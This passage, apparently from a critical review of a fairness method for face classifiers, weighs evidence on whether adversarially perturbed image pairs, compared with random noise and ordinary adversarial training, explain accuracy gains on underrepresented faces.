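These results count against two of the rival explanations. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on the exceptions under both training methods, so general robustness doesn't explain the improvement. Random noise raised that accuracy by only about one point, compared with 3.7 and 9.4 points for the full method. Longer training is also unlikely to explain the improvement, since Lim and colleagues used the same training settings with and without the perturbations.

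In accuracy on all faces, however, random noise alone provided 5.1 of the 6.7 points that the full method gained with Learning from Failure. Lim and colleagues attribute Learning from Failure's low accuracy to overfitting on the few exceptions. Their result shows how noisy copies of almost any kind can improve the accuracy of an overfitted classifier, which may also be what happened to the smile classifier.

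They also plotted the main classifier's features for perturbed and real photographs in two dimensions. Among young faces, the perturbed photographs overlapped with real photographs of young men, who are the exceptions in this group. This is some evidence that the perturbed copies can resemble real photographs of the other sex in the classifier's features, although such plots can distort distances and may hide differences.

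This result is the best independent support available for the perturbed pairs, along with Zhang and Sang's smaller gaps on ordinary photographs. But it supports the plain attack less than the full method, which includes a term that protects the age prediction. A test for dependence has to leave that term out. Without it, the attack beat random noise on the exceptions by 1.2 points with ordinary training and 1.9 points with Learning from Failure, and individual runs varied by similar amounts. The attack also targeted a biased age model in extremely imbalanced data, where sex and the model's age prediction were almost interchangeable. With a sex layer on an ordinary smile classifier, the attack may change quite different features.

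A more direct check would be to score many classifiers with perturbed pairs and controls, then fine-tune them and see whether those with the highest scores improve most on ordinary photographs. Shukla could have started with the eight classifiers in the ASAC table, but doesn't report such a score for any of them.
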